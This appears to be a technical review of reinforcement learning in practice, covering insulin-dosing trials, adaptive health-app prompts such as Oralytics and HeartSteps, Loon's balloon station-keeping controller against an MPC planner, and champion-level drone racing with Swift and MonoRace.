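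### Randomised trials and insulin pumps

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with the control group that the earlier one lacked, but it tested a different system, iNCDSS. Some of the same Shanghai researchers took part. iNCDSS uses machine learning on hospital records, and the report does not describe it as reinforcement learning. The researchers randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three hospitals to receive insulin doses either set by iNCDSS and confirmed by a doctor or set by senior specialists.

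Over five days, patients in the system's group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6 per cent in the specialists' group. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. This was enough to rule out a loss of 6 points or more, which was the trial's aim, but not to establish an advantage, since the interval includes 0. Patients also varied more than the planners had expected, with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points instead of 12. If the true advantage is 2.7 points, a trial would need roughly 590 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A system that matches senior specialists would still be useful in hospitals that have none, but the trial took place only in specialist wards.

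In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) found seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025, including this one. None reported an increase in severe lows. The review covers everything from dose calculators to automatic pumps and counts any adaptive or data-driven method as AI, so its favourable safety findings are not evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

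Commercial pumps already adjust insulin automatically without reinforcement learning. Most use MPC, which Rodrigues and colleagues call the conventional algorithm, or proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets the dose from the current glucose error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. One of the seven trials replaced an MPC program with a neural network about 300 times smaller and tested it on six adults for a week. On past data, 99 per cent of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original program's, and none differed when glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L. Engineers can check such a network dose by dose against a controller they already trust, but they can't check a policy that learns its own doses from a reward in this way. The more such a policy improves on existing practice, the less a comparison with existing doses can confirm that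 it is safe.

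## Phone prompts that adapt while patients use them

The agents for sepsis and insulin learned from hospital records or simulated patients because a bad dose can do serious harm. A badly timed phone message does much less harm, so the designers of some health apps let an agent learn from people as they use the app. Oralytics, which prompts people to brush their teeth, did this in a trial in Los Angeles in 2023 and 2024. Its forerunner, HeartSteps, prompts people to walk. People who get too many prompts start to ignore them or delete the app, so the agent has to learn when a prompt is worth the interruption, with at most a few hundred decisions per person to learn from.

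### What the two agents observe

HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion to be active. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent used in the second version, which was designed for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. A wrist tracker and a phone supply the observations, which include the person's location, the temperature, and step counts for the last 30 minutes and the previous day. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after the decision. On this scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as from 1,000 to 2,000, so one long run does not dominate what the agent learns. The agent sends nothing if the sensors suggest that the person is driving.

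Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing times. An electric toothbrush records how long and how hard the user brushes. The agent observes whether it is morning or evening, how well the user has brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The score for each session is the seconds of brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, with a maximum of 180. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. If the agent decides to send a prompt, another program picks the text at random. The text may contain an offer of a chance to win a gift for the user or a charity, a question, or a comment on recent brushing.

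### Allowing for tired users

Both agents are modified contextual bandits. A pure bandit ignores the later effects of a prompt, so the designers added its delayed cost themselves.

HeartSteps keeps a running measure of recent prompts, called the dosage. At each decision time the agent multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the previous decision time. Constant prompting pushes the dosage towards 20, and without prompts it halves in a little under three days. Every night the agent solves a small MDP in which suggestions affect the future only through the dosage. The solution gives the expected future loss from one more suggestion, which the agent weighs against the immediate gain.

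Evidence from the first version of HeartSteps supported this design. In that study, 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days, and a program sent suggestions at random with a probability of 0.3. Liao and colleagues report strong evidence that the suggestions' effect on walking faded the longer people were in the study. Suggestions also seemed to work less well when people had recently received many of them.

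Oralytics handles the problem more simply, by subtracting a penalty from the brushing score. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied one penalty to a prompt if the person had recently brushed well (a score above 111) and had received prompts at more than about half of recent decision times. A second penalty applied if the person had received prompts at more than about 80 per cent of those times, however well they brushed. The researchers chose this method because they expected too little data to learn a full Markov decision process.

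They tuned the size of the penalties in a simulator built from an earlier study of 13 people, none of whom had received any messages. They therefore had to assume how simulated users would react to prompts and how quickly those users would tire of them. If the penalty is too large, the agent will withhold useful prompts, and it cannot learn that the penalty is wrong because the penalty is part of its reward.

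### Thompson sampling

Both agents choose by Thompson sampling. Each agent keeps a probability distribution over how much a prompt helps. To decide whether to send a prompt, it draws one number at random from that distribution and sends the prompt if the number is positive. The probability of sending a prompt therefore equals the probability, under the agent's distribution, that prompts help. When this probability is near one half, the agent tries both actions often, and as it moves toward zero or one, the agent mostly takes the action it estimates to be better.

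Suppose there is only one kind of situation, and the agent starts with a probability distribution for the effect of a prompt, centred on 0 extra seconds of brushing with a standard deviation of 17 seconds, the value Oralytics used for a prompt's basic effect. Half of this distribution lies above zero, so the agent sends the first prompts with a probability of 50 per cent. After 100 sessions, 50 with a prompt and 50 without, the prompted sessions score 15 seconds higher on average. The Oralytics designers assumed that factors missing from the agent's data make single scores vary with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so this difference has a standard error of 62 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or about 12.5 seconds.

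The agent combines the old belief with the new result, giving each a weight of one over its variance:

new mean = (old mean/s² + difference/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the old belief and e is the standard error of the result. The new variance is 1/(1/s² + 1/e²). The updated belief has a mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 10, with 83 per cent of it above zero. The agent therefore sends about 83 prompts in the next 100 sessions. Suppose the prompted sessions now score 5 seconds lower than the others.

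| | Sessions with and without a prompt | Observed difference | Belief afterwards (mean, standard deviation) | Probability of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0, 17 | 50% |
| First batch | 50 and 50 | +15 | 9.8, 10.0 | 83% |
| Second batch | 83 and 17 | −5 | 5.8, 8.6 | 75% |

The second batch changes the belief less than the first, partly because 17 sessions without a prompt are too few for a good comparison. The real agents use the same method with a separate effect for each observation, so a prompt can be worth sending in the evening but not in the morning. In HeartSteps, the drawn number must exceed the expected future loss instead of zero.

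### Pooling data across users

One person provides very little data. In a week with 14 decisions and seven prompts, the standard error of the difference is 33 seconds, so the same 15-second advantage would raise the probability of a prompt from 50 to only 58 per cent. Even after all 140 decisions in the trial, the standard error would be more than 10 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for 72 people.

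Oralytics learned one policy for everyone and updated it each Sunday from all the data so far. If prompts help some people and annoy others, the agent learns only the average effect, unless its observations distinguish the two groups. HeartSteps instead learned a separate policy for each person, starting from a prior based on the first HeartSteps study.

After the Oralytics trial, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a simulator fitted to the participants to compare pooling data across participants with learning separately for each one (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). The average score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 with separate learning. They concluded that pooling had been worthwhile, but the gain was about 0.3 seconds per session, and there was no detectable difference for the participant at the 25th percentile.

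### Estimating the effect of prompts afterwards

Researchers also want to know whether the prompts worked. This kind of trial avoids the confounding that weakens the sepsis studies, because the system randomizes each prompt. It also records the probabilities it used, so analysts know the behaviour policy and don't have to estimate it.

Data collected adaptively can still give a biased estimate of a prompt's effect. Suppose prompts have no effect, but chance makes each attempt look like a gain or a loss of 10 seconds with equal probability. An agent stops if the first attempt shows a loss and tries once more if it shows a gain. Its average result will be −10 seconds half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 10 a quarter of the time. The expected average is −2.5 seconds, although the true effect is 0. The bias arises because the agent stops after an unlucky first result and never collects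 the later results that would correct it.

Analysts can correct for this by weighting each result by one over the probability of the action taken, as in importance sampling. The correction fails if a probability is 0 and becomes very noisy if it is close to 0, so HeartSteps kept the probability of a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8. The bounds also make the comparison between prompting and not prompting more precise, because neither becomes too rare. With 100 sessions and the noise assumed above, the standard error of the difference is 12.5 seconds if half the sessions have a prompt, 15.6 if 80 do and 63 if 99 do. However, the lower bound means HeartSteps would send about 45 suggestions over 90 days even to someone for whom they were useless.

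*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) also describes a third app, MiWaves, which sends prompts to help young adults use less cannabis. According to *reBandit* (2024), its agent keeps probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and replaces Thompson sampling's sharp cut-off at zero with a smooth curve. Oralytics did the same with its own bounds. With the sharp cut-off, if a prompt has no effect, the probability of sending one never settles, because chance decides whether the agent's belief about the effect lies slightly above or below zero, and two runs of the same trial could end with very different policies. With a smooth curve, the probability settles at one value as the belief narrows. This stability matters more when the agent pools data across participants, because chance results among the early ones then affect the prompts that everyone else receives.

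### What the Oralytics trial found

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 70 days each. An engineering fault spoiled the data from seven people, leaving 72.

To find out whether the agent had learned anything, Trella and colleagues tracked the ratio of its estimated benefit from a prompt to its uncertainty each week. Because this ratio could rise by chance, they also simulated 500 trials for each situation, with prompts having no benefit in that situation, for comparison. The agent learned that evening prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, and the ratio moved away from the simulated ones. It also learned that a morning prompt was not worth sending to people who already brushed well, had received more prompts and had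 opened the app. In a third situation, the ratio rose convincingly, but the simulated trials produced similar rises.

The first two results are interesting because they differ from the agent's starting assumptions. Its designers had expected a prompt to add 53 seconds if the person had opened the app the day before, and nothing otherwise. But Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations. If these were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual by luck, at least one would look unusual 56 per cent of the time. The simulator also doesn't allow a prompt to make the next brushing worse, so it cannot represent a person who brushes less because the app annoys them.

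Patients may not have benefited even if the agent learned. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes the trial as one-arm, so everyone received the app. Because the prompts were randomized, researchers can estimate how one prompt affects the next brushing, an analysis that Trella and colleagues planned for a later publication. The trial cannot show how the whole app compares with no app. It also cannot show that learning helped, because that would require a group that received as many prompts at random times.

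The brushing figures do not suggest a large change. Participants scored zero at 48 per cent of decision times and averaged 131 seconds at the others. In the two earlier studies without any messages, people skipped 38 and 48 per cent of sessions. Those studies had different participants, so the comparison can neither prove nor rule out a benefit. Brushing is also a proxy for disease, the outcome dentists care about. Trella and colleagues planned to start the next phase, a randomised controlled trial with a redesigned agent, in spring 2025.

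### Failures and backups

Most of the problems in operation came from the software around the agent. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the main safeguard. Every morning the system made a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days available to each phone, and if the agent failed, the phone kept using its last schedule. For the first day, the schedule used current observations. For the next two weeks, it used the latest known brushing score and assumed that the person had not opened the app. After that, each prompt had a probability of 0.5.

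The agent's server went down twice, for two days each time. Stored schedules covered 23 participants during the first outage and 24 during the second. Three times, the system could not read its database and sent prompts at random with a probability of 0.5 instead. When data about app use failed to arrive, the system stored the affected records but did not learn from them. These measures did not save the data of the seven lost participants.

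A phone fetched its new schedule only when the person opened the app, so the latest policy was slowest to reach people who seldom opened it. Yet one of the situations in which prompts seemed to help was when a person had not opened the app the day before.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures that the automatic checks missed or were not designed to catch. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The agent was working, but another program had sent out blank schedules without waiting for the agent's output. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the agent's list was not updated, and one person received the decision meant for another. The MiWaves server also ran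 out of memory twice. Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts, which may be the fault people fear most from a learning system.

### Whether a deployed agent should keep learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent in use should never stop learning if it still receives a reliable reward and its task is too complex to solve completely beforehand. People change, partly in response to the agent itself. Equipment ages, designers revise their goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover. A frozen policy gets worse until someone notices and retrains it. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and updates its policy about every two hours. They credit this kind of online learning with 21 per cent fewer suggestions and a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that programmers accept about the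 same number of suggestions with fewer interruptions, a result that designers of health apps also want.

Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Oralytics made 10,080 decisions for its 72 participants, a number Cursor Tab reaches in about two seconds. With so much less data, a health app that updated its policy as often as Cursor Tab does would mostly be responding to noise.

The argument for freezing a policy is that researchers can test it thoroughly and know exactly what they tested. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a frozen policy either deteriorates or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. In Oralytics, though, the learning system also needed people to restart the server and spot the blank schedules.

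Researchers running publicly funded trials in the United States must register the treatment in advance, and Trella and colleagues (2024) point out that changing the algorithm midway makes it hard for others to know what participants received or to repeat the study. Oralytics met this requirement by keeping the learning rule fixed while the policy changed. Such a trial tests the learning rule rather than a single policy, because someone who joined in September received prompts from a different policy than someone who joined in the new year. A health service that wanted to use the final policy unchanged would need a new trial of that policy.

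A policy can handle some changes in its users without continuing to learn. For example, if prompts lose their effect at a predictable rate, a frozen policy that takes the dosage into account can send fewer of them. Continued learning helps with changes that nobody predicted, provided that the agent's observations still reveal them. Gazi and colleagues note that health technology can change so much within a few years that the variables themselves are different. If a new toothbrush sensor measures something different from the old one, people have to redesign the agent because it cannot adapt to the new sensor by learning.

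Some researchers favour a cycle in which the agent learns during a deployment, and they then analyse the data and revise the agent for the next one. HeartSteps is following this cycle. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) builds the simulator and the agent's starting beliefs for a forthcoming trial, using data from heart patients in rehabilitation who received activity suggestions at random twice a day for about three months. A trial could test whether learning during use adds anything to such revisions by assigning some participants to the learning agent and others to a frozen copy of its starting policy.

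## Keeping stratospheric balloons in place

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, trained a balloon controller entirely in simulation and then flew it without further learning, whereas the agents that send phone prompts keep learning while people use them. Loon's balloons floated about twice as high as airliners fly and gave people on the ground internet access, but only while a balloon stayed near them. The balloons had no propellers and could only go up or down, so they steered by finding an altitude where the wind blew the right way, as Loon's chief technology officer, Salvatore Candido, explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020). He and Marc Bellemare of Google led the work, which their team published in *Nature* the same year.

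According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google later released, such a balloon sinks when a pump forces air into its outer envelope, making it heavier. It rises when it lets air out, which takes almost no energy. Solar panels run the pump by day, but at night the pump and the communications equipment draw on the same battery, so a balloon that sinks too often in the evening may lack the power to steer before dawn.

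### Observations, actions and reward

The agent must keep the balloon within a horizontal distance of 50 km from a ground station. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a balloon drifts from the centre to the edge in less than three hours. Every three minutes the agent chooses to rise, sink or stay at its altitude. Two days contain 960 such decisions, so there are 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences, a number with 459 digits. Candido uses this number to explain why Loon could not simply search for the best sequence.

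The balloon measures the wind only where it is. For every other altitude the agent has a forecast, which may be wrong. A statistical method called a Gaussian process combines the measurements with the forecast. Suppose the forecast wind at the balloon's altitude is 4 metres per second but the balloon measures 7. The method raises the predicted speed by nearly 3 metres per second just above and below the balloon, and by very little 2 km higher. It also gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the measurements. The agent observes the predicted winds and their uncertainties at the altitudes it can reach, along with the balloon's condition, such as its battery charge. Because it can't observe the actual winds at other altitudes, the task is only partially observable, and moving to a new altitude can be worthwhile just to measure the wind there.

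The reward for each step is 1 inside the 50 km radius. Outside it, the reward falls with the distance d:

r = c × 2^(−(d − 50)/h)

where c is less than 1 and h is the distance over which the reward halves. With c = 0.4 and h = 100 km, for example, a balloon 150 km away receives 0.2 and one 250 km away receives 0.1. If the reward were 0 everywhere outside the radius, a balloon that had drifted far away would get no credit for coming closer. The agent also loses part of its reward for using power.

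The reward is the same everywhere inside the radius, although Candido says that a balloon closer to its target gives more stable service. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows the trained agent keeping to the edge of the area, where it could stay in range for longer. Loon's earlier hand-written controller, StationSeeker, steered balloons towards the centre, and the wind then pushed them out. The agent's strategy is better for this reward, but customers near the centre might have preferred a balloon that passed overhead more often.

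### Training on past winds

The winds used for training came from records of past winds that weather services reconstruct from measurements and models. These records are too smooth, and an agent trained on them alone would never encounter a wrong forecast. According to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020), the researchers therefore added random noise to expose the agent to a range of possible winds. This is a form of domain randomisation focused on the part of the simulator most likely to be wrong. Training covered tens of millions of simulated flight hours, or more than a thousand years.

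The Balloon Learning Environment is a separate program from Loon's simulator but works in a similar way. A neural network trained on past winds generates a new wind field for each trial. The agent receives this field as its forecast, and the simulator adds noise to it to produce the wind that moves the balloon. A safety layer stops the pump when the battery is nearly empty. Loon also put a safety layer around the controller it flew.

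### Learning the distribution of returns

Loon's agent used distributional Q-learning, which estimates how likely each possible return from an action is, rather than only the expected return. Suppose a balloon can either stay in a wind it has measured or climb to one it hasn't. The measured wind will keep it in range for 12 of the next 24 hours. The unmeasured wind will keep it in range for all 24 hours if the forecast is right and for none if it is wrong, with equal probability. Both actions have an expected return of 12 hours, so ordinary Q-learning would store the same number for each.

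The version Loon used, quantile regression DQN, stores a set of quantiles instead. A quantile at level τ (tau) is the value below which a share τ of the results fall. With four quantiles, the estimates would be:

| Action | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Climb | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 12 |

In the basic form of the method, each estimate rises by ατ when a result is above it and falls by α(1 − τ) when a result is below it, where α is the step size. At τ = 0.125, a fall is seven times as large as a rise, so the estimate settles where results above it are seven times as common as results below it or, as in this example, at the lowest result. The size of the error does not affect the size of the step, so one extreme result cannot move an estimate far. Like DQN, the agent bootstraps, but from each quantile of the next state instead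 of a single value.

The standard method then chooses the action with the highest average, so it would still rate staying and climbing equally. Predicting the spread does not make the agent cautious unless the designer changes this rule, for example by ranking actions by their lower quantiles. The benefit comes during training, because the network has to learn what makes results vary, such as an uncertain forecast, and this probably helps it predict the average too. Will Dabney and colleagues reported that their quantile version scored significantly higher on Atari games than several improved forms of DQN. Candido does not say how much it contributed to the balloon controller.

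### The flights over Peru and the Pacific

Loon first flew a learned controller in July 2019 over Peru, while StationSeeker controlled a second balloon nearby. Neither balloon needed human intervention, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. But a single pair of balloons can perform differently by luck, since a slightly different position may put one in a better wind.

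The main test lasted 39 days and used a later version, Perciatelli44. Balloons flew for nearly 3,000 hours in total over a point in the equatorial Pacific where StationSeeker was known to perform very well, which makes the comparison more convincing. Candido reports that the learned controller kept balloons within 50 km more often and used less power, but he gives no figures for either. StationSeeker approached the target quickly, often overshot and had to turn back, while Perciatelli44 moved less and saved its energy for when it had drifted out of range.

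*KEBBABS* (Feri and Gasparotto, 2026), a proposal to search for dark matter with a laser beam between two balloons, gives the time within 50 km as 79 per cent for the Pacific mission. Other published figures are lower. The trade publication AI Business gives StationSeeker's average as 40.5 per cent, and Schuler, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give 55 per cent for Loon's learned controller. These two lower figures probably come from simulations over many locations, because 40.5 per cent would be a poor result at a site where StationSeeker excelled.

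Loon soon put the learned controller into normal service. The company closed in 2021 and published its flight data, which Feri and Gasparotto use to estimate how the distance between two drifting balloons changes.

### A planner in the same simulator

The flights compared the learned controller with hand-written rules, but not with model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with an explicit model and replans as it goes. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in the Balloon Learning Environment in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*.

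Their planner avoids searching 3⁹⁶⁰ sequences by treating the action as a continuous quantity, from pumping at full power to venting at full rate. It scores each plan by the squared distance from the station plus a penalty for a low battery, so lower scores are better. They rewrote the simulator's equations so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the whole plan's score. The planner starts from the best of about a hundred rough plans, most of which head for a random altitude. It then changes all the actions a little in the direction that lowers the score, up to about 100 times. Time within the radius would not work as the score, because a small change to a plan usually leaves that time the same and gives the planner no direction to follow.

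Each plan covers 12 hours, and the planner makes a new one every 72 minutes. It assumes that the wind at each altitude stays constant for those 12 hours and is the same wherever the balloon drifts. It also treats its wind estimates as exact, but its model of the balloon uses the same physics as the simulator. Both controllers had the same corrected wind predictions and flew the same 10,000 simulated two-day trials, at random places within 10 degrees of the equator.

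| Average per trial | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Reward, as defined for Perciatelli44 | 513 | 426 |
| Low-battery violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The planner kept the balloon in range for 1.8 more hours a day, a relative improvement of 24 per cent. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the 95 per cent intervals extend only about 0.6 points either side of each percentage. Pasetsky and colleagues had compared different settings for the planner on the first 1,000 trials, which could have inflated its result, but their figures imply the same margin of about 7.7 points on the other 9,000. The planner needs about 120 times as much computing, which hardly matters when a decision can take minutes.

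The planner still beat Perciatelli44 when it used a crude model that held the balloon's volume, temperature and battery constant. It fell behind only when it looked just 90 minutes ahead or replanned every 9.6 hours. Correcting the forecast with the balloon's own measurements helped more than using the full forecast of how the wind varies across space and time. A second planner, which averages over random plans instead of improving one step by step, did only slightly better than Perciatelli44 on the first 1,000 trials, staying in range for 30.1 per cent of the time against 29.6. It also ended the flight early through excess pressure in 92 of those trials.

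### When learning is needed

Pasetsky and colleagues rule out a badly chosen reward as the reason for Perciatelli44's lower score, since the planner earned more of that reward too. They suggest that the network may be unable to represent a good enough policy, or that it needed more training. They propose testing this by training the same network to imitate the planner. If the network succeeds, its design was adequate and the original training was the problem.

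A third explanation is that Perciatelli44 was trained in Loon's simulator but tested in a different one. It therefore faced a reality gap, while the planner had the new simulator's equations. Google also trained a version further. Pasetsky and colleagues cite one result of about 38 per cent for this version and calculate about 34 per cent from another. On these figures, the extra training would close between 30 and 80 per cent of the performance gap. The comparison is rough because Google has not published how it produced this version.

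Either way, the result undermines the argument that planning is impractical because there are too many sequences and the forecasts are too poor. Where a designer has a usable model and minutes to compute each decision, there needs to be a reason to use learning instead of a planner. Learning still has the advantage when computing is scarce, as it may be for a company steering a large fleet, and perhaps when the model is badly wrong. When Pasetsky and colleagues increased the noise in the wind, Perciatelli44 began to outperform the planner at about three times the normal level. The planner treats every wind estimate as exact, so when the estimates are wrong, it plans in detail for the wrong winds. Perciatelli44 caps extreme wind speeds before they enter its network, which may have made it less sensitive to the noise.

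The real stratosphere might be on either side of that crossover. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB*, another balloon simulator, comes with a warning that forecasts are occasionally wrong about the wind's direction by as much as 180 degrees and typically give only 5 to 10 values over 10 km of altitude. If such errors are common where a balloon flies, the planner's lead could shrink or disappear. A planner that accounted for the uncertainty in each wind estimate might keep its lead.

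The simulation therefore does not overturn the flight result, in which a learned controller beat a good hand-written one in real winds. Nobody has reported flying this planner against Perciatelli44. If real flights varied as much as the simulated trials, detecting a 7.7-point difference between them with 80 per cent probability would take about 270 independent two-day flights for each controller. Loon's 3,000 hours amount to about 60 such flights, all at one place. Flying the two controllers side by side would reduce the number needed, because both would meet the same winds.

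### Season and region

A balloon can hold its position only if it can reach winds that blow in different directions, and whether it can depends on the place and the time of year. In the middle latitudes, the stratospheric wind usually blows from the west in winter, as the wind below it does, so every altitude may carry the balloon the same way. In summer the stratospheric wind blows from the east, so the balloon can change altitude to drift back.

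Schuler and colleagues, at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, studied this with balloons designed for short flights. They trained DQN agents in simulation on the winds of different months and scored each forecast by the variety of its wind directions. Success depended on the season and the region as well as on the agent. A percentage of time in range therefore means little unless the wind conditions are also known. Perciatelli44, for example, stayed in range 79 per cent of the time over the Pacific but 32 per cent in the Balloon Learning Environment. Both tests took place near the equator, so neither shows how it would perform in a winter further north, where even the best possible policy might fail to keep the balloon in range.

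## Racing drones against human champions

Loon's balloon controller had three minutes for each decision and could often recover from a poor one, whereas a racing drone has about a hundredth of a second and can crash after a small mistake. In drone racing, pilots steer four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show the view from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system developed by a team led by the University of Zurich. Swift raced three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races, using only the sensors and computers it carried.

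### From camera image to command

Reinforcement learning produced only the last stage of Swift. In the earlier stages, a camera unit estimates the drone's position and speed by tracking visible features from one image to the next and combining their movement with readings from motion sensors. Small errors accumulate, and they grow quickly when fast flight blurs the images. A neural network therefore detects the corners of the gates, and Swift compares them with its map of the track to work out where the drone is. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain measurements, uses this position to correct the estimate.

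The policy is a small neural network with about 21,000 adjustable parameters, and it never receives an image. Its input is 31 numbers: the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and the previous action. Each action is four numbers, the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes. Human pilots send the same commands. A conventional PID controller converts them into motor commands. That controller is part of the agent's environment, so the simulator had to reproduce it, including its quirks, and does so with an error below 1 per cent.

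### The reward

At each step, Swift's reward in training is

r = λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + λ₂ exp(λ₃δ⁴) + r_cmd − r_crash

where the λs are fixed weights. The distance to the centre of the next gate is d, so the first term pays the agent for every bit of progress. A reward only for winning would come too rarely for an untrained policy to learn from.

In the second term, δ is the angle between the camera's axis and the next gate, and λ₃ is negative, so the reward is highest when the camera points at the gate. On the real drone, seeing the gate makes the position estimate more accurate. In simulation, the errors in that estimate do not depend on where the camera points, so only this term rewards the agent for looking at the gate. The term r_cmd discourages fast rotation and abrupt changes of command. The penalty r_crash is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the flying area. A crash also ends the run,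 so the agent gets no reward for further progress.

The formula has no term for time. Over a lap, the progress terms add up to roughly the total distance between the gates, however long the lap takes. A faster drone still collects more reward because it covers more distance in a training run, which is limited to 1,500 steps. Discounting adds to this advantage.

### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

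Kaufmann and colleagues fitted the simulator's aerodynamic formulas to flights on the race track and modelled how the battery's voltage drops under load. The simulator was still not accurate enough, so they measured its remaining errors and added corrections for them.

The researchers first trained a policy with PPO for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. This policy then flew three full runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in all. A motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the hall that locates the drone precisely, supplied the policy with the drone's position, while the researchers also recorded the position estimated from Swift's own sensors. The difference between the two positions is the sensing error, and the difference between the drone's real acceleration and the simulator's prediction is the error in the dynamics.

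The sensing errors were partly random, so the researchers modelled them with Gaussian processes, which Loon had used for winds, and drew a new, plausible sequence of errors for each simulated run. The errors in the dynamics were largely repeatable, so a simple lookup was enough. For each simulated moment, the program finds the five most similar of 800 to 1,000 recorded moments and adds their average error. For example, if the simulator predicts an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, and the real drone's acceleration was on average about 3 lower than predicted in those five moments, the corrected value is about 27.

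The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of flights and corrections changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round was enough for this track.

In simulations with realistic errors, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a learned policy without corrections, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a controller that used MPC to follow a precomputed path. Swift completed a lap every time, and none of the others ever did. But Swift had trained on the same model of the sensing errors that the test used. The other controllers completed more of the track when the researchers gave them that model too, though only Swift finished reliably. The races are better evidence because the errors in them were real.

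### The 25 races

A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a lap of 75 m. The first drone to complete three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift.

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying more slowly. These results show clearly that Swift was fast. Its 15 wins in 25 races are weaker evidence that it was more likely to win than its opponents, because an evenly matched racer would win at least that many about 21 per cent of the time.

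Some of Swift's speed came from advantages unrelated to its policy. It reacts in about 40 milliseconds, whereas expert pilots take about 220, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in the extra time. Swift can also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel, but the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's. Swift gained most at the start and in tight turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it plans further into the future than human pilots, who look about one gate ahead.

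The policy receives no information about its opponent's position. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flies for the fastest expected time, so it may take too much risk when it is ahead and too little when it is behind. It was also not trained to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do. Its gate detector relies on the track looking as it did in training, so a change of lighting could make it fail. Because the corrections depend on the track, the drone and the sensors, a new track would require new flights with motion capture.

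### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from Delft University of Technology that won the main time trial and the knockout tournament against human pilots at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers, not the researchers, built the drones, chose the hall and laid out the 11-gate track. They allowed no motion capture and no precise measurement of the track. Each drone had motion sensors and a single camera with a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line and so distorts fast movement.

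Like Swift, MonoRace locates itself by finding gate corners and comparing them with a map. Its policy is about half the size of Swift's, with three layers of 64 units, and runs on the drone's small flight-control chip. The policy commands the four motors directly, 500 times a second, so it doesn't need the conventional controller that Swift's policy relied on, which can behave unpredictably when the motors are near their limits.

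The Delft team also trained differently. They estimated the drone's properties from fast flights. Instead of modelling the remaining errors, they used heavy domain randomisation, varying nearly every property, such as drag and motor strength, mostly by 40 to 50 per cent in either direction. The policy then flew the real drone without further training. This suggests that domain randomisation failed in Swift's simulated tests more because of how the policy in those tests was trained than because of the method itself.

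A crash or repair could tilt the drone's camera by a degree or two, enough to spoil the position estimate, and the team had no motion capture to correct the error. After each crash or repair, they flew the drone round the track under a cautious policy and recorded images from the camera. A program calculated where the gates should appear in those images, then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted gates overlapped the visible ones as closely as possible.

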